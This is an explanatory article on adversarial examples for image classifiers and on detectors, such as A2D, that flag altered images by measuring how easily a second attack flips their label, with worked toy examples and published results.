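# Detecting adversarial examples by attacking the input a second time

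## What are adversarial examples, and how is a detector judged?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that the image network AlexNet recognised correctly and changed them by amounts a person can hardly see, and AlexNet then labelled all of them "ostrich". The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the digits nearly unreadable still left a classifier right about half the time, while designed changes less than a tenth as strong brought its accuracy to zero. More recently, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports the same weakness in most networks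 of this type, which is a standard design for image recognition.

Engineers can respond by hardening the classifier so that it labels even altered images correctly, or they can leave the classifier alone and put a detector in front of it. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) review such detectors in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* and describe them as third parties that reject adversarial inputs and let clean ones pass. Here, a clean image is one that nobody has altered to fool the classifier.

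### The classifier and its decision boundary

An image classifier takes pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes one score per class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the raw scores, or logits, as Z(x). The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities. The class with the largest number is the predicted label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two largest logits are equal and the predicted label changes.

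The gradient measures how fast a score rises or falls as each pixel gets brighter. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the image.

A toy classifier makes this concrete. It reads images of three pixels and knows two classes, A and B. Let the logit of B exceed the logit of A by

f(x) = 3x₂ − 4x₃ + 1.85.

For the clean image x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.90), this gives f = −0.25, so the label is A, with a softmax probability of 56%. The boundary is the plane f = 0. The gradient of f is (0, 3, −4) everywhere, so brightening the second pixel or darkening the third moves the image towards B, while changing the first has no effect on f.

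Experiments mostly use three collections of images. MNIST contains handwritten digits in ten classes, each a greyscale image of 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, also in ten classes. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, which the network Inception v3 takes as input at 299 by 299 pixels with three colour channels. Success on MNIST is weak evidence that a detector will work on the other two, and the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues lists detectors that did well on MNIST and badly on CIFAR-10.

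### How large is a change?

An adversarial example x′ must lie close to the clean image x, and "close" needs a measure. Three are in common use. The L0 size of a change is the number of pixels it touches, the L2 size is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images, and the L∞ size (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel. Suppose an attacker moves the toy image to x′ = (0.20, 0.53, 0.86). The change is (0, 0.03, −0.04), so

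- L0 = 2
- L2 = √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05
- L∞ = 0.04.

None of the three measures matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge, but people usually see no difference when the values are small. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that small changes to an image can greatly change a network's output because networks behave almost linearly and images have very many pixels. If a linear score has n weights of average magnitude m, changing every pixel by ε, each in the harmful direction, shifts the score by ε·m·n. The shift grows with n, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε.

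### The standard attacks

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks on classifiers into two families by what the attacker optimises. A fixed-budget attack tries to make the classifier as wrong as possible with a change no larger than a set size. A minimal-perturbation attack (called "minimum-norm" in many papers) looks for the smallest change that flips the label. Detection by a second attack depends on this difference, because it determines where the altered image ends up relative to the classifier's decision boundary.

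The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the simplest fixed-budget attack. Goodfellow and colleagues move every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss L, a number that is large when the classifier gives the true label y a low probability:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

With ε = 0.1, the toy image becomes (0.20, 0.60, 0.80) and f rises to 0.45. Dividing f by the length of the gradient, which is 5, shows that the image is now 0.09 beyond the boundary. The clean image was 0.05 from the boundary on the other side, and an ε of about 0.036 would have been enough to reach it, but FGSM always takes the full step. In one 2014 experiment with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a network mislabelled 89.4% of the FGSM images, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%.

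Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned FGSM into the basic iterative method, BIM. It takes many small steps and after each one clips the image back into the permitted range around x:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₙ, y))}.

They chose the number of steps so that the image could reach the edge of the budget. For a budget of 16 brightness levels out of 255, their rule gives 20 steps of one level each, and the formula does not include stopping when the label flips. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works the same way but starts from a random point inside the permitted range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients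 alone would do much better. Most tests of classifiers still use fixed budgets. The benchmark RobustBench, for example, ranks models with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence at one chosen budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticise this practice because rankings shift when the budget does.

DeepFool belongs to the other family. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, pretend at each step that the classifier is linear, with gradient w, and jump straight to the nearest point of the boundary:

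δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖².

They repeat this until the label changes, then enlarge the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. For the toy classifier, one jump is enough, and it equals the change (0, 0.03, −0.04) measured above. After the extra 2%, the image lies 0.001 past the boundary, ninety times closer than the FGSM image. Real networks also show a gap, though the published figures are for distance from the clean image, not from the boundary. On the ImageNet network GoogLeNet, DeepFool's average change was 0.19% of the image's L2 size. FGSM needed 4.7%, using the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of images.

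The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) keeps the L0 size small. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) compute how strongly each pixel influences each class and change the most useful pixels first. On MNIST, they succeeded 97% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. The attack stops when the classifier outputs the target label or when it reaches a preset limit on changed pixels, so successful examples also tend to lie near the boundary.

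Carlini and Wagner choose a target label t and look for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the target's logit rises relative to the largest other logit, and stops falling once the target leads by κ, the confidence margin. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack searches for the smallest c that still produces the wrong label. With κ = 0, any lead is enough, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that any slight further change may then undo the misclassification. A larger κ pushes the image further into the wrong class. A lead of 10 makes the target about 22,000 times as probable as the next most probable class, and in the toy classifier κ = 0.45 would put the image as far past the boundary as FGSM did. A detection result for the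 Carlini-Wagner attack therefore means little without the value of κ.

Some attackers see only the predicted label, not gradients or scores. The Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered image that already has a wrong label and gradually moves it towards the clean image while keeping the label wrong. HopSkipJump works similarly but estimates a gradient direction from the labels it receives. Both shrink the change as they run, so they finish close to the boundary. Research on label-only attacks continues. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) presents a new one, DPAttack, and compares it with HopSkipJump and other attacks.

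No practical algorithm is sure to find the smallest adversarial change, and Scionis and colleagues treat the distance that an attack returns as an upper bound on the true minimum. An attack's strength also depends on how well it is coded, so a detector that catches a weak implementation has passed an easier test. *AttackBench* (2024) scores attacks by how closely they approach the best result that any tested attack achieved. Cinà and colleagues report from that project that one attack, a refined version of PGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another.

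### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector computes a score for each incoming image and rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), for instance, trains a separate model to label images as clean or adversarial and leaves the classifier unchanged. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags.

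A detector might give four clean images the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four adversarial images the scores 4, 5, 7 and 9. If it rejects every image that scores above a threshold of 3.5, it catches all four adversarial images but also rejects one clean image, for a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 25%. With a threshold of 6.5, the detector accepts every clean image but also half of the adversarial ones.

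AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. The example has 16 such pairs, and the adversarial image scores higher in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Researchers can use AUROC to compare detectors without agreeing on a threshold, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far still use it as their main measure. But a deployed detector needs a single threshold, and one that allowed no false alarms in the example would catch only 50% of the adversarial images.

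The detection rate also depends on which images are counted. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful attacks, meaning images that fool the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues called every image their methods produced "adversarial", whether or not it fooled a classifier. Detection rates from papers with different conventions are not directly comparable.

### What the attacker knows

Descriptions of attackers usually start with what they know about the classifier. A white-box attacker has its architecture and weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs. Attackers also differ in what they know about the detector, which Aldahdooh and colleagues grade as zero, limited or perfect knowledge. A detector-unaware attacker tries to fool only the classifier. A detector-aware attacker knows at least what type of detector is in place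 and adapts the attack to evade it. A white-box attacker may still be unaware of the detector, so the label "white-box" is not enough to judge how hard a test was. Vashagh and Razavi-Far evaluate their detector with four attacks that try to fool the classifier and detector together. This is a sensible precaution because adaptive attackers have often evaded detectors that had looked reliable.

*Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) detects adversarial examples by attacking every incoming image, whether or not it has already been attacked, and measuring how much effort it takes to change the label. If the label changes unusually easily, the image is treated as adversarial, on the reasoning that most attacks leave an adversarial image just across the decision boundary, while clean images tend to lie farther from it.

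## Why should an attacked image react more strongly to a second attack?

During training, every image passes through the network many times, and each pass adjusts the weights to make the correct label more probable. If the network generalises well, new images of the same kind can also be changed slightly without changing their label. Zhao and colleagues therefore expect clean images to lie "relatively far" from the decision boundary. An invisible change can still carry a clean image across the boundary, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) note in *Robustness of classifiers* that images often lie very close to it. The argument only requires attacked images to lie closer to the boundary than clean ones.

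Attackers usually want to keep the change to the image small. Once the label has flipped, changing the image further gains them nothing, so a minimal-perturbation attack stops just past the decision boundary. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument for the Carlini-Wagner attack and also gives a convergence proof for that attack.

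A second attack needs only a very small change to flip the label of such an image. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) formalizes this for an ideal first attack. Let δ be the smallest change that flips the label of the clean image x. The attacked image x + δ then lies almost on the boundary, and the smallest change that flips the label again is approximately −μδ, where μ is barely above zero. The defender doesn't know x or δ, but if the classifier is roughly linear nearby and only two classes compete, the second attack can get the direction of −δ from the gradient at the attacked image. This often restores the original label, though a detector only needs to measure the size of the reaction.

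### Where the argument can fail

The claim about where attackers stop is the weakest, because fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM and PGD need not stop at the boundary. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) distinguishes two versions of BIM by their stopping rule. BIM-A stops as soon as the label flips, while BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps and ends well beyond the boundary. According to *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), an attacker can also use the budget to influence how far past the boundary the image goes.

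LocalSearch and HopSkipJump both attack without gradients. LocalSearch changes a few pixels at a time and measures the effect on the classifier's probabilities. Morimoto and colleagues expect it to end relatively far from the decision boundary, unlike HopSkipJump. Targeted attacks that aim for a very improbable class need larger changes, and the path back to the original class may pass through other classes.

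The claim about training fails when the classifier is poor or the image is ambiguous. A clean image near the boundary reacts to a second attack like an attacked image does, and the detector raises a false alarm.

The second attack can also fail to find a short path back to the original class. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes regions far from the boundary where the gradient nearly vanishes, and a second attack that relies on gradients may stall there. This does no harm if the image is clean, because clean images should look hard to move to another class. But an adversarial image pushed deep into the wrong class may look equally hard to move, and the detector then accepts it as clean.

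### A linear example

Consider a classifier with two inputs, on an arbitrary scale, and the score

s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b.

A positive score means the input gets the original label, and a negative score means it gets the wrong one. The weight vector w = (3, 4) has length 5, so an input with score s is |s|/5 from the boundary. A clean input with a score of 10 is therefore 2 from the boundary.

An attacker who stops at a score of −0.05 has moved the input by 2.01, so the second attack needs to move it only 0.01, one two-hundredth of the clean distance. An attacker who continues to −10 has moved the input by 4, so the second attack must move it back by 2. That is the same distance as for the clean input, so it no longer distinguishes the two. At a score of −15, the distance is 3, and the attacked input looks safer than the clean one. Some detectors are built on the opposite assumption and flag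 inputs that resist a second attack.

To erase the signal, the attacker has to change the image about twice as much as the attack otherwise requires. Whether anyone would notice depends on where the clean image started, since a change too small to see may still be invisible when doubled.

The same geometry governs the gradient, which sets the direction of a second attack's first step. With two classes, the loss for the predicted label is log(1 + e^(−|s|)), and its gradient has length

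5 / (1 + e^|s|).

This is about 0.0002 for the clean input and 2.4 for the input at −0.05, more than 10,000 times as large. For the input at −10, it drops back to the clean value. *Are $L_2$ adversarial examples intrinsically different?* (Li, Wang and Wu, 2020) derives a similar relation for networks with many classes and calls the length of this gradient "input sensitivity".

Li and colleagues then measured the gradients on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Attacks that keep the L2 size of the perturbation small, such as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, produced images with clearly larger gradients than clean images. L∞ attacks produced images whose gradients were not clearly different from those of clean images. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the gradients alone reached an AUROC of 0.98 against both DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, but 0.86 against untargeted PGD and 0.64 against targeted PGD. They attribute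 the difference to the distance measure. However, all their L2 attacks were minimal-perturbation attacks, while their L∞ attacks, FGSM and PGD, had fixed budgets, so the difference could equally well be due to where each attack stops.

### Why not use random noise?

If attacked images lie so close to the boundary, a defender might detect them by adding random noise and checking whether the label changes, as many detectors do. Rottmann and colleagues describe the second attack as a specialised version of this test. It searches for the worst direction instead of testing average ones, as random noise does.

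In a linear classifier, only the part of a change that lies along the weight vector w affects the score. For a random change in d dimensions, that part is typically 1/√d of the change's length. Fawzi and colleagues proved that random noise must therefore be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change to reach the boundary. This factor is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 400 for the ImageNet networks they used. They extended the result to boundaries with small curvature. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives the same scaling for those two kinds of noise.

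To check the theory, Fawzi and colleagues chose random subspaces with m dimensions and looked for the smallest label-flipping change inside each. The predicted size is √(d/m) times the unrestricted minimum. Across four combinations of network and dataset, the average size was within 10% of the prediction, even when m was a hundredth of d. More recently, Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, compared the effects of noise and attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 95.01% on clean images, 93.49% with small random noise, and zero under PGD.

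The factor √d multiplies the distances of clean and attacked images alike, so the difference between them remains under noise but is harder to measure. If the boundary is flat, noise reaches it only when the typical change per pixel is about as large as the image's L2 distance from the boundary. For an image 0.01 away, this means changing each pixel by about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, but for an image 2 away, it means changing each pixel by twice the full brightness range, which is impossible. Half of all random draws also push the image away from the boundary, so a detector needs many draws per image. Noise can therefore expose an image that has barely crossed the boundary, but it struggles to tell a distance of 0.5 from a distance of 2, while a second attack can measure both.

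*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) starts from the same premise about the boundary, but instead of adding noise, it covers parts of each image and observes how the classification changes.

### The first experiment

Tabacof and Valle earlier added random noise to clean and adversarial images and counted how many changed their label. In *Properties of adv−1*, Worzyk and Kramer (2018) used a second attack instead of noise. Their "adv−1" images are adversarial examples made from other adversarial examples. Rottmann and colleagues credit Worzyk and Kramer with being the first to propose detecting attacks this way.

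The researchers used five attacks: FGSM, BIM, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner and the virtual adversarial method, another gradient-based attack. With each, they made 1,000 adversarial images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, except for JSMA on ImageNet, which needed too much computing power. They kept only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Then they ran every attack on all the adversarial images and compared the L2 size of this second change with that of the change the same attack had needed on clean images.

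For each group, they calculated the mean and its 99% confidence interval. They looked for cases in which the whole interval for clean images lay above the whole interval for adversarial ones:

- On MNIST, this happened with FGSM, JSMA or Carlini-Wagner as the second attack, for every first attack except BIM.
- On CIFAR-10, FGSM as the second attack separated the means for all five first attacks. JSMA and Carlini-Wagner did so for four of the five.
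- On ImageNet, FGSM and Carlini-Wagner worked for three of the four first attacks, and BIM was again the exception.

The attack settings help explain this pattern. Worzyk and Kramer increased FGSM's ε step by step until the label flipped, which turned FGSM into a rough minimal-perturbation attack. Its good results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary FGSM with a fixed ε. They ran BIM with their software's default settings, and BIM in its original form continues after the label has flipped. That would put the BIM images deep inside the wrong class, as the geometric argument predicts for such an attack. This does not explain why FGSM as the second attack separated BIM images on CIFAR-10 but not on the other two collections.

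In *Adversarials−1 in Speech Recognition*, Worzyk, Niewerth and Kramer (2020) applied the idea to voice commands instead of images and identified adversarial inputs with 99.9% accuracy in certain cases.

Worzyk and Kramer concluded that a threshold should be able to separate clean from adversarial images, but they did not test one. A difference between the means is much weaker evidence than a working detector. A confidence interval shows how precisely the mean is known, and it shrinks as the number of images grows, however widely the individual images scatter. Suppose the distances in both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and the means differ by a fifth of that standard deviation. With 1,000 images in each group, the 99% confidence intervals for the means do not overlap, but the AUROC is only 0.56, and a threshold that flags 5% of clean images catches about 7% of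 adversarial ones.

Pu and colleagues ran into this problem on CIFAR-10 when they measured how much noise changed the outputs of a network's neurons. Adversarial images scored higher overall, but some clean images scored higher than some adversarial ones. A single score per image could not reliably separate the two groups, so they trained a small network on the detailed pattern of changes.

The 2018 comparison also differs from real use because Worzyk and Kramer kept only images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Their ImageNet classifier was 78% accurate, so a deployed detector would also receive many clean images that the classifier gets wrong, and some of these probably lie near a boundary.

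### Measuring the distance more directly

An attack's result depends on the attack as well as on the image. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used CLEVER, a method that samples gradients around an image, fits a statistical distribution to the steepest ones and estimates the smallest change that would flip the label. A higher score means that the image is harder to flip. They took the first 100 test images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10 and scored them before and after four attacks:

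| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean | 3.56 | 0.385 |
| After FGSM | 0.109 | 0.274 |
| After BIM | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| After JSMA | 0.055 | 0.013 |
| After Carlini-Wagner | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

The Carlini-Wagner images, made with a confidence margin of zero, lie almost on the boundary. Their average score is almost 9,000 times lower than that of clean images on MNIST and 770 times lower on CIFAR-10. BIM, the exception in Worzyk and Kramer's experiment, also leaves images close to the boundary here, but Zhao and colleagues used BIM-A, which stops when the label flips.

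The effect is weakest for FGSM on CIFAR-10, where the clean score is only 1.4 times the adversarial one. The 90% confidence intervals overlap widely, from about 0.20 to 0.57 for clean images and from 0.11 to 0.44 for attacked ones. The argument fails here in two ways, since FGSM does not stop at the boundary and the clean images were not far from it to begin with. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which labelled only 80.3% of test images correctly, so most attacks on clean images succeeded easily. When they used a different network with 90.5% accuracy and the same FGSM budget, the AUROC of a detector that used BIM as its second attack rose from 0.71 to 0.90. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because the two networks differ in more than accuracy.

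Zhao and colleagues also measured the distance to particular classes. For an attacked image, the second most probable class is often the original one, and the scores for reaching it were about as low as those for changing the label at all. Reaching the fifth most probable class was much harder. For Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST, the score was 0.138 instead of 0.0004. The extreme weakness of these images is therefore towards their original class, and a second attack aimed at an arbitrary class would miss most of it.

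CLEVER is too slow to use as a detector. On a single graphics card, one score for an arbitrary change of label took about 450 seconds on MNIST and 1,150 seconds on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues therefore instead used the effort an ordinary attack needs, which they found rises with the CLEVER score.

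## How do detectors measure the reaction and turn it into a verdict?

A detector needs a number it can compute for each incoming image and a rule that turns that number into a decision. Worzyk and Kramer measured the size of the change made by the second attack but did not test a decision rule. Later detectors measure how far the classifier's output moves under the second attack or how many steps that attack needs. Others skip the second attack and use only the gradient that would have started it. The choice of measurement determines which second attacks a defender can use and affects which first attacks escape detection.

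### Measuring the change in the output

A detector can measure how much the second attack lowers the probability of the input's label. Suppose the second attack on the linear classifier from the previous section always moves the input by 0.5, straight towards the boundary, which changes the score by 2.5. The clean input's score goes from 10 to 7.5, and the probability of its label falls only from 99.995% to 99.94%. For the attacked input with a score of −0.05, the probability of the wrong label drops from 51% to 8%. An attacked input with a score of −10 reacts exactly like the clean one.

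Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Detection by Attack*, built a detector on this kind of reaction. They call the second attack an "undercover attack", because it looks like an attack on the system while it defends it. The procedure is:

1. Make adversarial examples, add them to the training data and train the classifier on the mixture.
2. Attack every incoming input.
3. Pass the classifier's outputs to a multi-layer perceptron, a small and simple neural network, which has learned from examples to label them clean or adversarial.

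The detector's average accuracy was 95.66% against attackers who did not know about it. Zhou and colleagues applied it to text as well as images and describe it as the first detector to work on both. The final step is easy to apply to text because a text classifier also outputs one number per class. The second attack has to change because a word can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can.

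They also report that detection held up when the first attack used larger changes or a higher confidence margin. This would not be expected from the linear example, where the reaction disappears as the attacker moves deeper into the wrong class. But a trained network can use any regular difference between the outputs for adversarial and clean inputs, even if the adversarial inputs react less.

This flexibility has two drawbacks. The small network depends on the adversarial examples in its training data, and Zhou and colleagues change the classifier in their first step, so someone who wants to protect a finished classifier would have to retrain it. The average accuracy of 95.66% also combines missed attacks with false alarms, so it does not measure how often the detector rejects clean inputs.

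### Counting the steps of the second attack

Zhao and colleagues' detector, A2D (short for "attack as defense"), leaves the classifier unchanged and measures attack cost, the number of iterations the second attack needs to change the label. If each iteration moves an input of the linear classifier by 0.03, the clean input takes 67 iterations and the attacked input at −0.05 takes one. An attacked input at −1 takes seven, and one at −10 takes 67, as many as the clean input.

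The running time of a one-step attack does not help distinguish adversarial images from clean ones. FGSM, for example, computes one gradient and takes one step, so it needs the same amount of computation for every image. *Attack as Detection* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared average running times on clean and adversarial images with a t-test, which estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the one observed would be if the true averages were equal. This probability was 0.82 for the one-step attack, which is no evidence of a difference, and below 10⁻¹³ for each of the four attacks used in A2D. Worzyk and Kramer could still use FGSM because they increased ε until the label flipped.

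An iterative attack can be just as uninformative if it always runs for a fixed number of steps, as BIM does in its original form. The defender therefore has to make BIM stop as soon as the label changes.

Zhao and colleagues chose their second attacks by experiment. They took the first 1,000 MNIST images, made adversarial versions with FGSM, BIM, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner, and timed eight candidate attacks on all of them. Four candidates dropped out:

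- FGSM took about as long on clean images as on adversarial ones.
- Carlini-Wagner gave unstable differences. It runs a binary search for the smallest change and may give up when the search stalls.
- LocalSearch often failed to change the label at all, which produced many outlying times.
- L-BFGS, an early optimisation attack from the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, separated the groups but was slower than the rest.

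They kept BIM in its usual L∞ form, BIM with steps of fixed L2 size, JSMA, and the label-only Boundary Attack. Together these cover the L0, L2 and L∞ measures. JSMA needs a target class, so they used the second most probable one, which for an adversarial image is often the original class. The Boundary Attack starts far from the input and moves towards it, so there is no first label flip at which to stop. They instead stopped it once the mean squared difference between its image and the input fell below 0.02.

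The iteration limit also matters. They raised BIM's limit from their software's default of 10 steps to 500 to get a clearer difference. With a limit of 10, an image that needs 50 steps and one that needs 400 both stop at the limit and look the same.

A2D measures effort by counting iterations, which gives a single number with an obvious meaning. Time would be the most direct measure, but it varies with the hardware and with whatever else the computer is doing. Zhao and colleagues also considered using the classifier's outputs, as *Detection by Attack* does, but give two reasons against it. First, some training methods can scale up the logits a hundredfold without making any image harder to attack. Second, the change in a network's output or internal neurons has so many dimensions that the defender needs another classifier to interpret it.

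An iteration count is also coarse, because every image less than one step from the boundary needs one iteration. On ImageNet, BIM needed an average of only one iteration for adversarial images and four for clean ones. Zhao and colleagues think this is why JSMA and the Boundary Attack, which take smaller steps on large images, did about as well as BIM or better on ImageNet. BIM was usually best on smaller images.

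### From a count to a verdict

A2D has two decision rules. The nearest-neighbour rule needs examples of both kinds of image:

1. Run the second attack on 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images and store the iteration counts.
2. Run the same attack on the incoming image.
3. Find the 100 stored counts closest to the new one (K = 100).
4. Reject the image if more than half of them come from adversarial images.

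To combine the four second attacks, the detector stores four counts per image, one from each attack, and looks for neighbours among these lists. Zhao and colleagues drew the adversarial half of the stored examples equally from every first attack in the test. They had reason to think this pooling would work, because when they used JSMA to attack clean images and adversarial images made with FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the average counts for the four adversarial groups were close to one another and far from the clean average.

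The choice of K matters little. On MNIST, raising it from 50 to 200 changed accuracy only from 97.6% to 98.4% on clean images and from 99.7% to 99.3% on adversarial ones. The choice of classification algorithm matters more, although the paper concludes that others give similar accuracy. A support vector machine, another standard method, correctly identified only 64.2% of clean and 77.9% of adversarial images from the same counts. The paper used default settings for it, so tuning might have helped.

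The z-score rule needs only clean images. It asks how many standard deviations the new count lies from the clean average:

z = (count − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean count for clean images and σ is their standard deviation. The image is rejected if z is below a threshold, which Zhao and colleagues set at −1.281552. In a normal distribution, 10% of values lie below this point, so about 10% of clean images should trigger a false alarm.

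Suppose, with invented numbers, that clean images need 120 iterations on average, with a standard deviation of 30. The cut-off is then 120 − 1.28 × 30, or about 82 iterations. An image that needs 60 has z = (60 − 120)/30 = −2, and the detector rejects it. An image that needs 95 has z = −0.83 and passes. An image that needs 200 has z = 2.67 and also passes, because under this rule high resistance is a sign that the image is clean.

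The rule assumes that the iteration counts of clean images roughly follow a bell curve. But counts cannot be negative, and very resistant images may give them a long upper tail. If the standard deviation were more than 78% of the mean, the cut-off would fall below zero and the detector would accept every image. When the counts do not fit a bell curve, Zhao and colleagues first apply a Box-Cox transformation, which raises the values to a power chosen to make their distribution more symmetrical.

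A detector that uses all four second attacks computes a z-score for each and rejects the image if at least two scores fall below the threshold. On MNIST, rejecting images with just one score below the threshold would have caught 99.9% of adversarial images but also rejected 25.2% of clean ones. Requiring all four scores to fall below it would have rejected no clean images but caught only 72.9% of adversarial ones.

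### How well A2D separates the images

Zhao and colleagues tested A2D on networks and attacks from earlier detection papers to compare it with each paper's own detector. The table gives the AUROC with the L∞ form of BIM as the second attack. The percentages in the headings are the classifiers' accuracies on clean images, and dashes mark combinations they did not test.

| First attack | MNIST (99.1%) | CIFAR-10 (80.3%) | CIFAR-10 (90.5%) | CIFAR-10 (96.2%) | ImageNet (77.4%) |
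|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 0.992 | 0.712 | 0.899 | 0.998 | 0.976 |
| BIM | 1.000 | 0.864 | – | – | – |
| JSMA | 0.992 | 0.955 | 0.989 | 0.996 | 0.981 |
| DeepFool | – | – | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.918 | 0.998 | 0.973 |

On the weakest CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC ranges from 0.998 for Carlini-Wagner, which stops just past the boundary, to 0.712 for FGSM, which does not. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low FGSM score to the classifier, whose clean images are almost as easy to attack as the adversarial ones, and FGSM scores do rise with classifier accuracy. However, the FGSM score of 0.998 on the classifier with 96.2% accuracy comes from an easier test. FGSM took an L2 step of only 0.016 on that classifier, while on the other two CIFAR-10 classifiers it could change every pixel by 0.05.

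The classifier doesn't fully explain the result either. An older detector reached 0.789 on the same FGSM images using local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how the network's internal representations of other images fill the space around the incoming one. The images therefore contained a signal that the iteration count missed. FGSM also remains relatively hard for newer detectors that do not attack the input. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.880 for FGSM on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.982 for PGD and 0.972 for AutoAttack.

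In the Carlini-Wagner row, the score unexpectedly falls from 0.998 to 0.918 on a better classifier, although the confidence margin was zero in both tests. One difference is the constant c, which was 0.02 in the first test and 0.6 in the second. A larger c gives more weight to producing the wrong label and less to keeping the change small, so the attack may have changed the input more than it needed to. Zhao and colleagues don't discuss this, but the score on a second MNIST network falls less, from 1.000 to 0.987, with the same change in c.

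The Boundary Attack was usually the weakest second attack. Against Carlini-Wagner on that second MNIST network, it reached 0.867, while BIM reached 0.987. On ImageNet, it did better than BIM, scoring 0.992 to BIM's 0.973. Because it needs only the classifier's output labels, it is a practical choice for a defender who cannot see the gradients.

AUROC leaves the threshold open, so they also measured the accuracy of complete detectors. In the preprint, Zhao and colleagues give the nearest-neighbour detector with all four second attacks an average accuracy of 99.36% on MNIST, 92.31% on CIFAR-10 and 94.48% on ImageNet. The published version has slightly different figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and adds false positive rates:

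| Dataset | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | False positives | Z-score accuracy | False positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 99.35% | 1.9% | 98.02% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.66% | 7.6% | 87.32% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet | 94.48% | 10.8% | 96.24% | 11.8% |

These accuracies are averages over groups of images, with one group for each first attack and one for clean images. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, clean images therefore count for a fifth of the result, and a detector that rejected every image would score 80%. The averages also combine attacks with different detection rates. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector caught 99.4% of DeepFool images, 89.9% of Carlini-Wagner images and 82.9% of FGSM images. The z-score detector caught 98.5%, 78.9% and 70.8% respectively.

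The z-score detector loses about five percentage points on CIFAR-10 and gains almost two on ImageNet, even though it was built without any adversarial images. It is therefore the more attractive rule for a defender who does not know which attacks to expect.

Combining second attacks improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the combination raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 87.9%, the best result for a single second attack, to 92.7%. On ImageNet, BIM with L2 steps alone did slightly better than the combination, with 95.1%. The single detectors had an advantage here, because each one learned from the same first attack it had to detect, while the combined detector learned from a mixture.

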